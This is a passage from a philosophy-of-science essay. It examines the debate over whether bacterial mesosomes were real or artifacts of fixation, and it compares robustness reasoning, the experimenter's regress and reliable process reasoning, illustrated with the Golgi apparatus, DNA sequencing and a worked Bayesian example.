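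Rasmussen's point was that agreement between methods did not settle the dispute. He can't have meant that microscopists ignored agreement, because the list includes comparison with independent methods. According to Nederbragt, Rasmussen attributed the outcome to fine details of methods and results, gradual changes in the principles microscopists applied, and negotiation within research groups. Rasmussen wrote that he wanted to show "the limits of formalizable validation", meaning roughly that microscopists could not have decided which results to accept by following a rule written in advance. In *Picture Control*, his book on the electron microscope in American biology, he argues more generally that scientists settle matters of fact only by agreeing on standardised "methods of inquiry".

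Rasmussen had less to say about why belief in the mesosome collapsed, but he thought the lack of support from biochemistry was important. If biochemists had traced some cellular activity to the mesosome, microscopists would have felt that their belief was confirmed.

Rasmussen found a comparable case in the 1950s, when microscopists disagreed about how to interpret micrographs of mitochondria. Porter and Palade used the electron microscope to locate reactions that biochemists had already discovered in isolated fractions of the cell. Their rival Sjöstrand tried to establish biochemical facts from the micrographs, and lost the dispute. Rasmussen hints that Sjöstrand lacked the social skills to get biochemists working on his theory. This may be true, but an alliance with biochemists also brings in evidence that does not come from a microscope, so the fact that the winners had better allies doesn't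 show that they won for social reasons.

### The experimenter's regress

Rasmussen compared the mesosome debate with a dispute in physics. In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that his detectors, large aluminium bars, had registered gravitational waves far stronger than theory predicted. Other physicists built their own detectors and found nothing. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied the dispute and argued that it involved a circular problem. A good detector is one that gives the correct result, but physicists need a good detector to find out whether such waves are reaching the Earth, and therefore what the correct result is.

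Collins called this the experimenter's regress. He held that experiments alone cannot break it, and that physicists escape it by using social criteria, such as a researcher's personality and style of presentation, the prestige of the research group and the authority of its opponents. Rasmussen thought mesosome research contained the same circle, which also ended with a change in the network of relations among scientists.

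The work of Higgins and Daneo-Moore is an example of what he could have had in mind. When freeze-fracture revealed few mesosomes in unfixed cells, they judged the technique to be at fault because they believed mesosomes were there. A sceptic could equally have concluded that the fixative produced the mesosomes seen in fixed cells.

Nederbragt doubts that the mesosome is a good example of the regress, because microscopists did not need mesosomes to establish that electron microscopy and osmium fixation were reliable. They could judge both methods by other structures, as Ryter and Kellenberger judged their osmium recipe by the appearance of the DNA. But a fixative can preserve DNA well and still fold membranes. Microscopists could therefore be confident in osmium generally without knowing whether it was reliable for mesosomes, so part of the regress remains.

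Experiments could still settle the dispute. Higgins and Daneo-Moore tested their explanation, that the path of the crack hid the mesosomes, and the result did not support it. Dubochet and colleagues later used frozen sections, which involved no crack. Neither test required anyone to know beforehand whether mesosomes exist. Prestige may have affected how quickly people accepted the results, but Collins's argument requires that the experiments be unable to decide the question.

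### Culp's two bodies of data

*Defending Robustness* argues, from what Culp considers a more complete reading of the research, that the more robust body of data eventually counted against the mesosome being a real structure. It also argues that microscopists used robustness, and were warranted in doing so, when they classed the mesosome as an artifact.

Rasmussen analysed the dispute from the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s, when the evidence was still divided. Culp's references continue to 1985 and include some of the strongest evidence against the mesosome. She cites the frozen sections of 1983 and a 1985 study of bacteria frozen very rapidly and then freeze-substituted. Ryter and Kellenberger, whose osmium recipe had done much to spread reports of the mesosome, co-wrote the 1985 study.

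According to Nederbragt, Culp counted the techniques of chemical fixation as support for the mesosome. She counted freeze-fracture and biochemists' failure to show that mesosomes had any special characteristics as evidence against it. She argued that the data for the mesosome stopped growing while the data against it continued to grow. She also argued that the chemical fixation techniques were less theoretically independent of one another than the techniques that counted against the mesosome.

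This last argument depends on how one tells techniques apart. Culp (1995), in *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, accepts that interpreting raw data always requires some theory. She counts two techniques as independent if interpreting their data relies on different theoretical assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on experiment in biology distinguishes this from using different physical processes, but notes that the two usually go together.

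The chemical fixatives glutaraldehyde and osmium tetroxide work by different chemistry, but a microscopist who trusts an image of a mesosome made with either one has to assume that the membrane stayed in place while the cell was dying. On Culp's criterion, the two fixatives therefore provide much less than two independent pieces of evidence.

We can apply her criterion to the main results by listing what a microscopist had to assume in order to trust each one:

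| Evidence | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Thin sections of chemically fixed cells | mesosomes common | the fixative does not fold membranes |
| Freeze-fracture of chemically fixed cells | mesosomes common | the fixative does not fold membranes |
| Freeze-fracture of unfixed cells, chilled and given glycerol | mesosomes common | cold and glycerol do not fold membranes |
| Freeze-fracture of unfixed cells without glycerol | mesosomes rare | freezing keeps mesosomes, and the crack reveals them |
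| Frozen-hydrated sections | no mesosomes | freezing keeps mesosomes |
| Biochemical studies | no chemical found only in mesosomes | a real organelle would have a distinctive chemistry |

Three rows favour the mesosome and three count against it, so simply counting techniques gives a tie. Grouping the techniques by assumption helps Culp's case, because the first two rows become one. It also weakens her case slightly, because both frozen preparations without glycerol depend on the assumption that freezing does not destroy mesosomes, so they are not fully independent either.

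The results that support Culp's argument are also mainly failures to find mesosomes. Insensitive techniques can all miss a structure that is present, each for a different reason. A negative result is informative only if the technique would have shown the structure had it been there. The frozen sections meet this condition, because they were sharp enough to show mesosomes. The biochemical result is weaker, because nobody had purified mesosomes to analyse.

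The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more general problem that scientists need a way to compare the robustness of two conflicting bodies of data before they can prefer the more robust one, and no defender of robustness has supplied a measure. That may not matter much in this case. The frozen sections avoided the suspect treatment altogether, which is a good reason to give them more weight than sections prepared with another osmium recipe. But this reason is specific to fixation and does not come from comparing the overall robustness of the two bodies of data.

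Nederbragt agrees with Culp about the relative independence of the techniques, but thinks she mixes two kinds of comparison. Chemical fixation and freezing are alternatives within electron microscopy, while biochemistry lies outside it. He calls the comparison of fixation with freezing "variation in independent methods" and keeps "multiple derivability" for agreement between methods that differ in both theory and technique. He adds that the freezing results can be read as failing to support chemical fixation, rather than as a second, more robust body of data. On that reading, the case for the mesosome never became robust within electron microscopy.

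Nederbragt thinks biologists rejected the mesosome because it lacked support at both levels. If biochemists had found evidence of mesosomes, that might have outweighed the negative results from freezing. If freezing had shown mesosomes but biochemistry had not, biologists might still have rejected them, though less readily. Rasmussen also remarked on the importance of biochemistry, but Nederbragt counts it as evidence. However, his ranking seems to favour distant methods too much. Finding enzymes in a purified sample of vesicles would have shown that the vesicles had their own chemistry, but not that they formed a bag inside the living cell, a question the freezing experiments address directly.

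### Two ways to read a gene

In her 1995 paper, Culp turned from the mesosome to Collins's regress, which she called the "data-technique circle". Scientists trust data because a reliable technique produced them, and trust the technique because it produces the right data. Culp argued that agreement between techniques with different theoretical assumptions breaks this circle, because it supports both the data and each technique without anyone needing to know the right answer beforehand.

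Culp's example is DNA sequencing, which determines the order of the four bases in a stretch of DNA. In one method, due to Allan Maxam and Walter Gilbert, chemicals break the strand at particular bases. In another, from Frederick Sanger's laboratory, an enzyme copies the strand, and altered building blocks stop the copying at particular bases. Both methods leave fragments of many lengths, and the lengths show where each base lies. The first method depends on theories of how certain chemicals attack DNA, and the second on theories of how an enzyme copies it. But researchers using either method sort the fragments by length on a gel, so an error in that step could affect both.

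Agreement between the two DNA sequencing methods is impressive because it is detailed. If each method produced one of the four bases at random, the chance of a match across twenty positions would be one in 4^20, or about one in a trillion. Two techniques that both show a bag of membrane agree about much less, and they could agree just because the membrane folds easily. The DNA methods also agreed with each other, whereas the mesosome techniques did not. The sequencing case therefore shows that robustness can break the regress in favourable conditions, but not how to resolve a dispute in which methods conflict.

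Nederbragt finds this example more convincing than Culp's account of the mesosome, but points out that the sequencing methods were helped by outside evidence. Gilbert recalls visiting a biochemist named Knowles with a colleague, Sutcliffe. The two visitors had the DNA sequence of a gene that makes bacteria resistant to penicillin, and Knowles had the amino acid sequence of the protein it encodes. They first used the protein sequence to check the DNA sequence, but soon they were also using the DNA sequence to put pieces of the protein in order and correct a few errors in its sequence.

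The comparison works better from DNA to protein than in reverse. Three bases specify one amino acid, but several different triplets can specify most amino acids, so researchers can predict a protein's sequence from the DNA but cannot fully recover the DNA sequence from the protein. Nederbragt concludes that protein analysis, a very different method, also helped to free DNA sequencing from circular reasoning. This supports Culp's general argument, since it adds another technique that rests on different assumptions. A comparison can also reveal which of two results is wrong, so disagreements need not be settled by counting the methods that support each result.

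Culp also made a stronger claim, that such techniques can free a result even from assumptions that an entire scientific community shares. They can, but researchers may not recognise when this has happened, because nobody lists an assumption that everyone takes for granted among the things two methods have in common. A bacteriologist comparing osmium with glutaraldehyde in 1965 would have noticed the difference in chemistry long before noticing that both gave the membrane time to fold. To judge whether techniques are independent, researchers need to know how each could fail, and they often learn this only after a technique has failed.

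### Rasmussen's reply

In 2001 Rasmussen replied to Culp and his other critics that they had failed to address his main argument. That argument was aimed at philosophers who hoped to counter sociological explanations of science by describing the methods scientists follow. He thought they described those methods too abstractly to succeed. Scientists on opposite sides of a controversy can all follow a principle such as "trust what independent methods agree on", because they interpret it in incompatible ways. The interpretations also change within a few years, and those changes can decide which side wins.

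In the 1974 counts, mesosomes appeared in 72% of fractures after glutaraldehyde but in only about 5% without a fixative or glycerol. A supporter of the mesosome could say that both preparations had detected it, the second inefficiently, while an opponent could say that fixed and unfixed cells had given conflicting results. Robustness reasoning depends on agreement between methods, but it includes no rule for deciding whether 5% and 72% agree.

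Microscopists also changed their minds about which procedures preserved specimens in a state close to life, though that remained the standard throughout. Culp cites a 1974 paper whose title refers to "close-to-life preservation" of mesosomes in *Staphylococcus aureus*. Nine years later, Lickfeld and Menge, who co-wrote it, worked with Dubochet on the frozen sections that provided evidence against mesosomes.

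Such changes favour a sociological explanation only if there was no good scientific reason for them. There were good reasons to put more trust in freezing, including the fact that mesosomes moved during fixation with glutaraldehyde. Specific evidence may settle a dispute that a broad principle leaves open. Rasmussen has a strong case against philosophers who expect the principle to settle disputes on its own. To show that social forces settled this one, he would also have to show that the specific evidence was insufficient, but by 1983 it was probably sufficient.

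Rasmussen's claim about changing methods is also disputed. Hudson (2003) argues in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* that the methods in the same research papers were more constant than Rasmussen allowed.

### Whether robustness was used, and when it would have worked

Culp's defence can be read as making three claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The first is that microscopists rejected the mesosome because of robustness. The second is that robustness pointed to the right answer, whether or not anyone followed it. The third is that it did so early enough to be useful, rather than only at the end. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, notices the ambiguity between the first two when he describes Culp as arguing that experimenters used robust reasoning "or could have used" it.

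Microscopists certainly compared methods, as Rasmussen acknowledges in his own list of their principles. In 1983 Dubochet and colleagues also presented their frozen sections as confirming an earlier finding that mesosomes were artifacts, which is some evidence that agreement mattered to them. But Culp makes a stronger claim, that microscopists compared two conflicting bodies of data and accepted the more robust one. The same experiments can be interpreted in other ways. Hudson thinks microscopists relied on procedures they had reason to trust, and Marcel Weber, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees an ordinary demonstration that fixatives cause mesosomes to appear.

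Better evidence that researchers use robustness reasoning would come from those who explained why they chose a second method. Nederbragt gives an example from research on whether bacteria enter cultured cells. In 1979 Hale and colleagues examined stained cells under a light microscope. They then checked the result with fluorescent antibodies, and also by killing the bacteria outside the cells with an antibiotic and counting the survivors. They described both checks as ways of validating the first method. Nederbragt found that most of the studies he collected, dating from 1916 to 1982, used at least two methods. However, he selected the studies partly because they illustrated this strategy, so they show that biologists sometimes use it, but not how often.

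On the second claim, Culp is right about the final state of the evidence. By the mid-1980s, freeze-fracture, freeze-substitution and frozen sections all counted against the mesosome, and its remaining support depended on treatments that disturb membranes. But using this case to test robustness means comparing the conclusion supported by robustness reasoning with the truth. The truth is known only through what microscopists eventually concluded. If they reached that conclusion by robustness, as Culp maintains, the two are bound to match and the test is circular. The test is better the more the case against the mesosome rests on other reasoning, such as direct evidence of what fixatives do to membranes.

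Rasmussen's criticism is strongest on the third claim. In 1968 robustness would have supported the view that the mesosome was real. Microscopists had seen it in many species and with more than one fixative. Nanninga had also just described mesosomes in cells he had frozen directly, so even a careful reader who insisted on a method without chemical fixation would have had one. From 1971 to the late 1970s, the results conflicted, and robustness did not clearly support either side. The evidence did not clearly favour one side until the early 1980s, with the frozen sections.

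A bacteriologist who followed robustness would therefore have been wrong about mesosomes in the 1960s, undecided for most of the 1970s and right by about 1983. This is close to what bacteriologists believed at each date, which fits Culp's view that they were following robustness but also means that robustness would not have corrected them any sooner. The first serious doubts arose when Nanninga compared how often mesosomes appeared in fixed and unfixed cells, even though his earlier pictures had already shown that the two methods agreed.

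## Hudson's alternative, trust in a reliable procedure

When fixed and unfixed bacteria gave different results, microscopists had to decide which preparation to trust. The philosopher Robert Hudson thinks this decision ended belief in the mesosome, and that agreement between methods had little to do with it. In 1999 he called the reasoning behind the decision "reliable process reasoning". *Seeing Things* (Hudson 2014) developed the idea into a general argument against robustness.

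The book adds three cases from physics. One is Jean Perrin's work on atoms, in which he reported estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, from thirteen independent methods. Philosophers often cite the agreement of those estimates as the model case of robustness, but Hudson concludes that Perrin was not reasoning from robustness. Jacob Stegenga, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that Perrin himself claimed to be. The other two cases come from research on dark matter and the expansion of the universe. *Robustness and dark matter observation* also finds limits to robustness arguments in dark matter research, though it argues that physicists need a common frame of reference for combining the results of different methods.

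### An inference both sides could use

Marcel Weber describes Hudson's view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012). Scientists trust data to the extent that they have reason to believe the process behind the data represents things faithfully. We can write the inference as follows:

1. A procedure reports that a structure is present, or that it is absent.
2. There is good reason to think the procedure reliable for structures of that kind.
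3. The report is therefore probably true.

One procedure is enough if the second step has good support. If two procedures conflict, the researcher accepts the report from the better-supported one.

Higgins and Daneo-Moore's 1974 paper defending the mesosome fits this form. They rejected the second step for freeze-fracture of unfixed cells because they thought the crack usually failed to reveal mesosomes in those cells. They accepted it for fixed cells and concluded that both kinds of cell contain mesosomes. Their reasoning went wrong because their beliefs about the crack were poorly supported.

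The 1983 paper by Dubochet and colleagues uses the same form of argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Their frozen sections showed no mesosomes. The sections had not been treated with fixative, solvent or stain, and they were sharp enough to show any mesosomes that were present. Both facts are reasons to trust the procedure, and neither depends on agreement with another method. Dubochet and colleagues added that their result confirmed earlier work, but on Hudson's view they could have left that out.

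In his 2003 reply to Rasmussen, Hudson argued that reliable process reasoning was the one constant method throughout the dispute. He may be right, but a method both sides used cannot explain why one side won. Rasmussen had made much the same complaint about robustness. The explanation has to come from the second step, where opinions did change.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudson also argues that microscopists would never have believed in mesosomes if they had relied on robustness. This claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence in 1968, when Nanninga had just described mesosomes in cells frozen without a fixative.

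Nederbragt objects that Hudson has the order of events wrong. Nederbragt imagines a student who joins his laboratory and fails to find bacteria inside cultured cells, where everyone expects them. The others remain sure that the bacteria get in, so they ask whether the student checked the acidity of the buffers, prepared the culture medium properly and really broke the cells open. Nederbragt calls this reliable process reasoning, and says researchers turn to it when a theory is still being developed or is under attack. The papers Hudson uses to illustrate it appeared after doubts about the mesosome had arisen. Nederbragt concludes that the reasoning was part of an effort to save the mesosome and did not cause its rejection.

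The 1974 paper was certainly an attempt to save a theory, but such an attempt can also produce evidence against the theory. The same group's timing study did so two years later, by showing that mesosomes moved during fixation. So Nederbragt is right about what prompted the reassessment, but the reassessment still contributed to the outcome.

### How a procedure earns trust

Hudson's account depends on how researchers support the second step. Weber reports that, in the mesosome case, various experiments showed that the fixatives directly damage membranes. Such damage can be detected without a microscope. For example, a living bacterium keeps a high concentration of potassium inside its membrane, so a chemist can add fixative to a culture and measure how much potassium leaks out. A leak would show that the fixative damaged the membrane, but not that the membrane folded.

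Weber thinks researchers used an ordinary way of showing that one thing causes another, John Stuart Mill's method of difference, rather than a special kind of reasoning. The experimenter compares two situations that differ in only one respect. If the effect occurs in only one of them, the factor that differs is its cause or part of its cause. The comparison fails if some other relevant factor also differs, as the buffer did between the two osmium preparations of *Methanobacterium*.

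Mill's method shows that fixation makes mesosomes appear in freeze fractures of *Streptococcus faecalis*. It does not show whether the fixative created them or only made them visible, as Higgins and Daneo-Moore thought. Ordinary causal reasoning can distinguish these possibilities with a further experiment in which they would have different effects. The timing study was such an experiment, because a mesosome that the fixative only made visible should have stayed where it was.

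One objection to Hudson is that all this support comes from other methods. Researchers trusted freezing partly because culturing showed that frozen yeast could keep growing after it thawed. Grados-Torrez and colleagues trusted their frozen plant membranes partly because these resembled what a light microscope showed in living cells. If researchers trust a procedure because it agrees with other procedures, Hudson's alternative looks like a form of robustness reasoning.

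Hudson's answer is a second principle, "targeted testing". When the evidence leaves several hypotheses open, a researcher looks for independent evidence that one of the available methods is trustworthy, then favours the hypothesis supported by that method. Stegenga reports that Hudson admits targeted testing resembles robustness but works hard to distinguish the two.

The mesosome suggests how robustness reasoning and targeted testing differ. Suppose a structure appears after chemical fixation but not after freezing. Someone relying on robustness would try a third method to see which result it matches. Someone using a targeted test would work out what effects a membrane-folding fixative should have and check for them. The potassium test does not measure mesosomes, so its result can neither agree nor disagree with what a micrograph shows about them.

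This distinction holds, but it only changes what needs independent checking. The evidence about a fixative also comes from some procedure, and a sceptic can ask why anyone should trust that one. Hudson's book ends by defending "methodological preservationism", a form of realism that gives naked-eye observation a fundamental role. Checking could then stop at something visible to the naked eye, such as colonies growing on a plate. But nobody can check a fold in a bacterial membrane by eye, so linking the colonies to the micrograph still requires many assumptions.

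Karaca (2022), in *Two senses of experimental robustness*, offers a way to connect the two positions by arguing that robust results require a robust procedure. He calls a procedure robust if it keeps doing what it is meant to do when its inputs vary, and results robust if independent methods converge on them. Karaca writes about particle physics, but the condition suits microscopy too. *Methanobacterium* fixed with glutaraldehyde showed internal membranes in one buffer and none in another, so agreement between this fixation and a second method would have meant little until somebody explained the difference.

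### What a less reliable method adds

Hudson also holds that once scientists have used the most reliable method available, they gain nothing from the others. He writes, in a passage that Stegenga quotes, that the other approaches "can be simply and safely ignored". Stegenga replies that Hudson treats reliability as all or nothing, when in fact it comes in degrees, so a method can be less reliable than the best one and still be informative.

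As a hypothetical example, suppose the best method reports a structure 95% of the time when it is present and 5% of the time when it is absent. A report is then 19 times as likely if the structure is there, so a researcher who began with even odds should be 95% confident after seeing one. A weaker method reports the structure 60% of the time when it is present and 40% when it is absent, so its report multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The researcher's confidence rises to about 97% if the weaker method agrees with the first and falls to about 93% if it disagrees.

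One weak method therefore makes little difference, and Hudson is right about that. But ignoring ten weak methods would be a serious mistake if their errors were independent and they all contradicted the best method. Together they would multiply the odds against the structure by 1.5^10, or about 58, and lower confidence in the structure to roughly 25%.

Stegenga's example comes from medicine. A single small randomised trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of death by 2%, while ten large case-control studies, which compare the histories of people with and without an outcome, find that it raises the risk by 1%. Many researchers consider randomised trials more reliable, but Stegenga thinks doctors clearly should not disregard the ten case-control studies. He adds that Hudson's advice violates the principle of total evidence, which requires a conclusion to take account of all the relevant evidence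 one has, and that Hudson does not defend this violation in his book.

The example is less one-sided than Stegenga suggests. Case-control studies often share a bias, because people who take a drug tend to differ from those who do not in ways that also affect their health. Ten studies with the same bias provide much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. The observations of osmium-fixed bacteria from many laboratories also shared a bias, and a bacteriologist in 1983 would have been right to give one set of frozen sections more weight than all of them.

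Hudson's deeper objection is that nobody has clearly defined independence between methods. Lisciandra (2014), in *Robustness analysis versus reliable process reasoning*, writes that scepticism about attempts to formalise robustness runs throughout Hudson's book. The philosopher Elliott Sober made one such attempt, comparing methods to witnesses. In his sense, two witnesses are independent if, once we know whether a claim is true, learning one's report doesn't help us predict the other's. Under that condition, two fairly reliable witnesses who agree provide stronger evidence than one.

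Hudson replies that the truth of the claim would also make a witness's report independent of itself. If so, by Sober's argument, hearing the same witness twice would be as good as hearing two witnesses. Stegenga shows that Hudson is mistaken. Suppose a witness reports a structure with probability 0.9 when it is present. Given that the structure is present and this witness has reported it, the probability that the witness has reported it is 1, but the probability that a second, independent witness reports it is still 0.9. Replaying a recording of the first report therefore adds no evidence, while the second witness's report does.

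Stegenga's reply saves Sober's proof, but it does not help a bacteriologist decide whether osmium and glutaraldehyde meet the condition. That practical difficulty is the strongest part of Hudson's objection. Stegenga is also critical of robustness, and wrote a paper about its problems in 2009. He concludes that it is useful but fallible, which he thinks should trouble philosophers who base scientific realism on it.

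Stegenga also objects that Hudson usually treats robustness as a way to gain confidence in the methods, whereas most people who appeal to it want more confidence in the thing detected. Stegenga thinks agreement between methods can increase either kind of confidence. Hudson's reading is fair to at least one opponent, Culp, who argued in her 1995 paper on DNA sequencing that such agreement supports both the data and the techniques.

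### Bechtel's three criteria

Hudson assumes that scientists have reasons to think a procedure reliable before they rely on what it shows. William Bechtel, a philosopher who studied how biologists adopted the electron microscope, doubts that they usually do. In *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience*, he observes that researchers depend on new techniques long before anyone understands how they work. His example is the silver stain that Camillo Golgi introduced in the nineteenth century. The stain made nerve cells visible because it darkened only a few of them, and a hundred years later nobody could explain why it darkened so few.

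Bechtel (1995), in *Deciding on the Data*, asked how cell biologists judged whether early electron micrographs showed artifacts. He found that they looked mainly at three things:

- whether the results were determinate, meaning that the technique repeatedly gave a well-defined pattern
- whether they agreed with the results of other procedures
- whether they fitted theories that researchers were coming to accept

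The second criterion is robustness, but Bechtel gives it a limited role. Scientists want a new instrument chiefly to show what older ones cannot, and they have nothing to compare those results with. Where they can compare, they often adjust the new technique until its results match those of the old one. Bechtel calls this calibration and regards agreement with existing techniques as at most a minimal check.

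Bechtel's history of brain research illustrates the other criteria. In the early nineteenth century Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud argued that speech depends on the frontal lobes. Other doctors found patients with frontal damage who could speak, and patients who had lost their speech without such damage. Because there was no reliable pattern, his colleagues dismissed the claim as an artifact. In 1861 Paul Broca examined a patient who had lost his speech and, after the man's death, found severe damage centred on one fold of the left frontal lobe. Further patients made the pattern clearer, though never perfect. The claim also became more plausible because the damaged area is close to areas that control the movements of speech.

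The mesosome satisfied all three of Bechtel's criteria in the mid-1960s. Microscopists repeatedly saw a well-defined bag, it appeared with more than one fixative, and it supplied the attachment point required by Jacob, Brenner and Cuzin's theory of chromosome separation. The criteria describe well what makes biologists confident, but here the confidence was misplaced. The third criterion, fit with theory, can add to misplaced confidence when microscopists already have the theory in mind as they interpret the picture.

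### The Golgi apparatus

Biologists can also mistake a real structure for an artifact. In 1898 Golgi used a version of his silver stain on nerve cells and saw a dark network inside them. Others reported a similar network, later called the Golgi apparatus, in many kinds of cell. Biologists argued for about half a century over whether it existed, because they saw it mainly after treating cells with silver or osmium, its shape varied with the cell and the recipe, and it was hard to make out in living cells.

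In 1949 George Palade and Albert Claude, two of the leading cell biologists of the time, published two papers arguing that the apparatus was a mass of myelin figures, coiled bodies that some lipids form when they take up water. They thought the figures developed while the cell was being prepared. Their criticism was serious, and it proposed a specific process by which preparation could have created the structure.

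In 1954 electron microscopists described stacks of flattened membrane sacs where the network had appeared. They had fixed their sections in osmium, so sceptics still had reason for doubt. Later evidence did not depend on osmium in the same way. Biochemists separated the stacks from broken cells and found that they contain enzymes that attach sugars to proteins. Microscopists have seen the stacks in rapidly frozen cells, and can watch the organelle in a living cell by attaching a fluorescent protein to one of its enzymes. Palade himself studied it in the 1960s. He and James Jamieson gave pancreatic tissue a brief supply of radioactive amino acids and tracked the newly made proteins through the Golgi apparatus on their way out of the cell.

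Palade and Claude had examined the procedure, as Hudson recommends, and had some reason to distrust it. But they mistakenly concluded that because a process could produce something like the Golgi apparatus, it had done so. The argument that mesosomes are artifacts because fixatives damage membranes has the same flaw. Both arguments need a test of whether the structure remains when the suspected process is absent. Mesosomes disappeared from rapidly frozen cells, while the Golgi apparatus remained.

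The Golgi apparatus did badly on all of Bechtel's criteria in 1949. It had no settled form, little support beyond the metal stains and no agreed function. The correct response was to leave open whether it was real. Neither robustness nor reliable process reasoning would have justified believing in it, and they didn't justify calling it an artifact either, because an unreliable procedure can still detect something real.

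Weber suggests that being able to isolate a structure is a kind of physical robustness that philosophers have neglected. Biologists can recover nuclei and mitochondria more or less intact from broken cells, then look for enzyme activity that matches the organelle's function. He says nobody managed this with mesosomes. Isolation can also create artifacts, as Weber acknowledges, and the vesicles that Popkin and colleagues collected from bacteria are a likely example. Isolated Golgi stacks are convincing because of their enzymes.

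### A difference in advice

Culp counts the 1983 frozen sections as an addition to the more robust body of data, while Hudson treats them as the product of a trustworthy procedure. Both would trust them over another set of osmium-fixed sections, so in this case a microscopist could follow either philosopher and accept the same result.

They disagree in substance about whether a less reliable method can add anything, and Stegenga has the better argument there. They would also give a researcher different advice about what to do next. In 1965, when nearly every picture of a bacterium seemed to show the same organelle, Hudson's principle gave little reason to look further. Osmium fixation had a good record, and, as Nederbragt says, researchers tend to reassess a method only when something has gone wrong. Robustness reasoning would have been a reason to try a different kind of preparation even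 though nothing seemed wrong.

By 1974 microscopists had images of both fixed and frozen cells, and the results conflicted. They could not use robustness to decide which to believe. Under Hudson's approach, they would test how the fixative and the fracturing of frozen cells each affected a membrane.

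## When agreement between methods is evidence

Agreement between methods is evidence that a structure is real to the extent that the methods would be unlikely to agree if it were not. Wimsatt, Hacking, Culp and their critics could all accept this. They disagree about how likely false agreement is in a given case, which depends on what could cause the methods to make the same error. A small calculation shows how much a shared source of error matters.

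### Four fixed preparations

All the numbers in this example are invented. A microscopist wants to know whether a bag of membrane is real, meaning that it was in the bacterium before preparation. Before seeing any evidence, the microscopist gives this a probability of 0.5. Four preparations then all show the bag. They differ in several ways, but all of them involve chemical fixation. The microscopist makes three assumptions:

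- If the bag is real, each preparation shows it with probability 0.9, whatever the others show.
- If the bag is not real, there is a probability of 0.15 that fixation creates it, and it then appears in every fixed preparation.
- If the bag is not real and fixation does not create it, each preparation may still show a false bag through some accident of its own, with probability 0.05.

If the bag is real, the probability that all four preparations show it is

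0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

If the bag is not real, either fixation created it or four separate accidents happened at once:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05^4 = 0.15 + 0.000005 = 0.150005

The likelihood ratio is 0.656 / 0.150, or about 4.4, so the four pictures are about 4.4 times more probable if the bag is real than if it is not. A prior of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 4.4 to 1, which is a probability of 4.4 / 5.4, or about 81%.

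Suppose the microscopist had instead treated the four preparations as independent. The chance that any one of them shows a false bag is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.1925, so a single picture has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1925, or about 4.68. Multiplying four such ratios gives about 478, and a probability of 99.8%. This calculation wrongly counts the risk from fixation separately for each preparation, as if the fixative might fold the membrane in one and spare it in the next. Wimsatt's formula p^m gives the right answer only when failures are independent.

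One fixed preparation alone would have raised the probability to 82%. The other three lowered it slightly, because in this example the artifact appears every time, while a preparation misses a real bag one time in ten. Real artifacts are less regular. If the false bag appeared only as often as a real one would, further fixed preparations would raise the likelihood ratio a little, but never above 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7, no matter how many laboratories repeated the work. That ratio corresponds to a probability of 87%.

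The ceiling depends on the probability the microscopist assigns to the risk from fixation. If that probability were 0.01 instead of 0.15, the four pictures together would have a likelihood ratio of about 66. If it were zero, each picture would have a ratio of 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, and the four together would have a ratio of about 105,000. Bacteriologists in the mid-1960s reasoned roughly as if the risk were zero, since few of them had reason to suspect that a fixative could produce something that looked like an organelle.

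The microscopist now prepares a fifth sample without a fixative. Whatever fixation does, this sample will show a bag with probability 0.9 if the bag is real and 0.05 if it is not. No bag appears. That result has a probability of 0.1 if the bag is real and 0.95 if it is not, so its likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.105. The odds that the bag is real fall from 4.4 to 0.46, and the probability falls to 0.46 / 1.46, or about 32%.

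That assumes that the unfixed preparation is good at showing real bags. If it would miss one 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.95, or about 0.63. The odds fall only to 2.8, and the probability to about 73%. The fifth preparation could also have shown the bag, with very different effects:

| Fifth preparation | Result | Probability that the bag is real |
|---|---|---|
| Another fixed one | bag | 80% |
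| Unfixed, misses 10% of real bags | bag | 99% |
| Unfixed, misses 60% of real bags | bag | 97% |
| Unfixed, misses 60% of real bags | nothing | 73% |
| Unfixed, misses 10% of real bags | nothing | 32% |

A method that often misses the bag still provides strong evidence when it detects one, provided it rarely produces false bags. How much a negative result counts against the bag depends heavily on the miss rate. With these numbers, the bag is still more likely real than not if the unfixed method misses more than about 22% of real ones.

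In 1974, Higgins and Daneo-Moore argued that the crack usually fails to reveal mesosomes in unfixed cells, which in effect means that freeze-fracture has a high miss rate. The frozen sections of 1983 did not depend on a crack. If we assume they have a miss rate of 10%, their negative result lowers the probability from the 73% in the table to about 23%. This calculation treats the two negative results as independent, although both would be misleading if freezing had destroyed the mesosomes.

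### Conditional probabilistic independence

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish two things that philosophers have meant by "independent". Methods are ontically independent if they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. Hacking had this in mind when he pointed out that two microscopes use unrelated physical processes, and so did Culp when she asked whether techniques share theoretical assumptions. The other kind, conditional probabilistic independence, concerns the probabilities of the results. For a hypothesis H and two results E1 and E2, it requires four things:

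1. P(H | E1) > P(H)
2. P(H | E2) > P(H)
3. P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H)
4. P(E1 and E2 | not H) = P(E1 | not H) × P(E2 | not H)

The vertical line means "given". Conditions 1 and 2 require each result to support the hypothesis by itself. Conditions 3 and 4 are Sober's requirement for independent witnesses, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, one result does not help us predict the other. When all four hold, the likelihood ratios of the two results multiply. Each ratio is greater than 1, so their product is greater than either, and the two results together support the hypothesis more than either does alone.

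The invented fixed preparations meet the first three conditions but fail the fourth. If the bag is not real, the probability that two of them both show it is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05², or about 0.152. Multiplying their separate probabilities gives 0.1925², or about 0.037, so false agreement is about four times as common as condition 4 allows.

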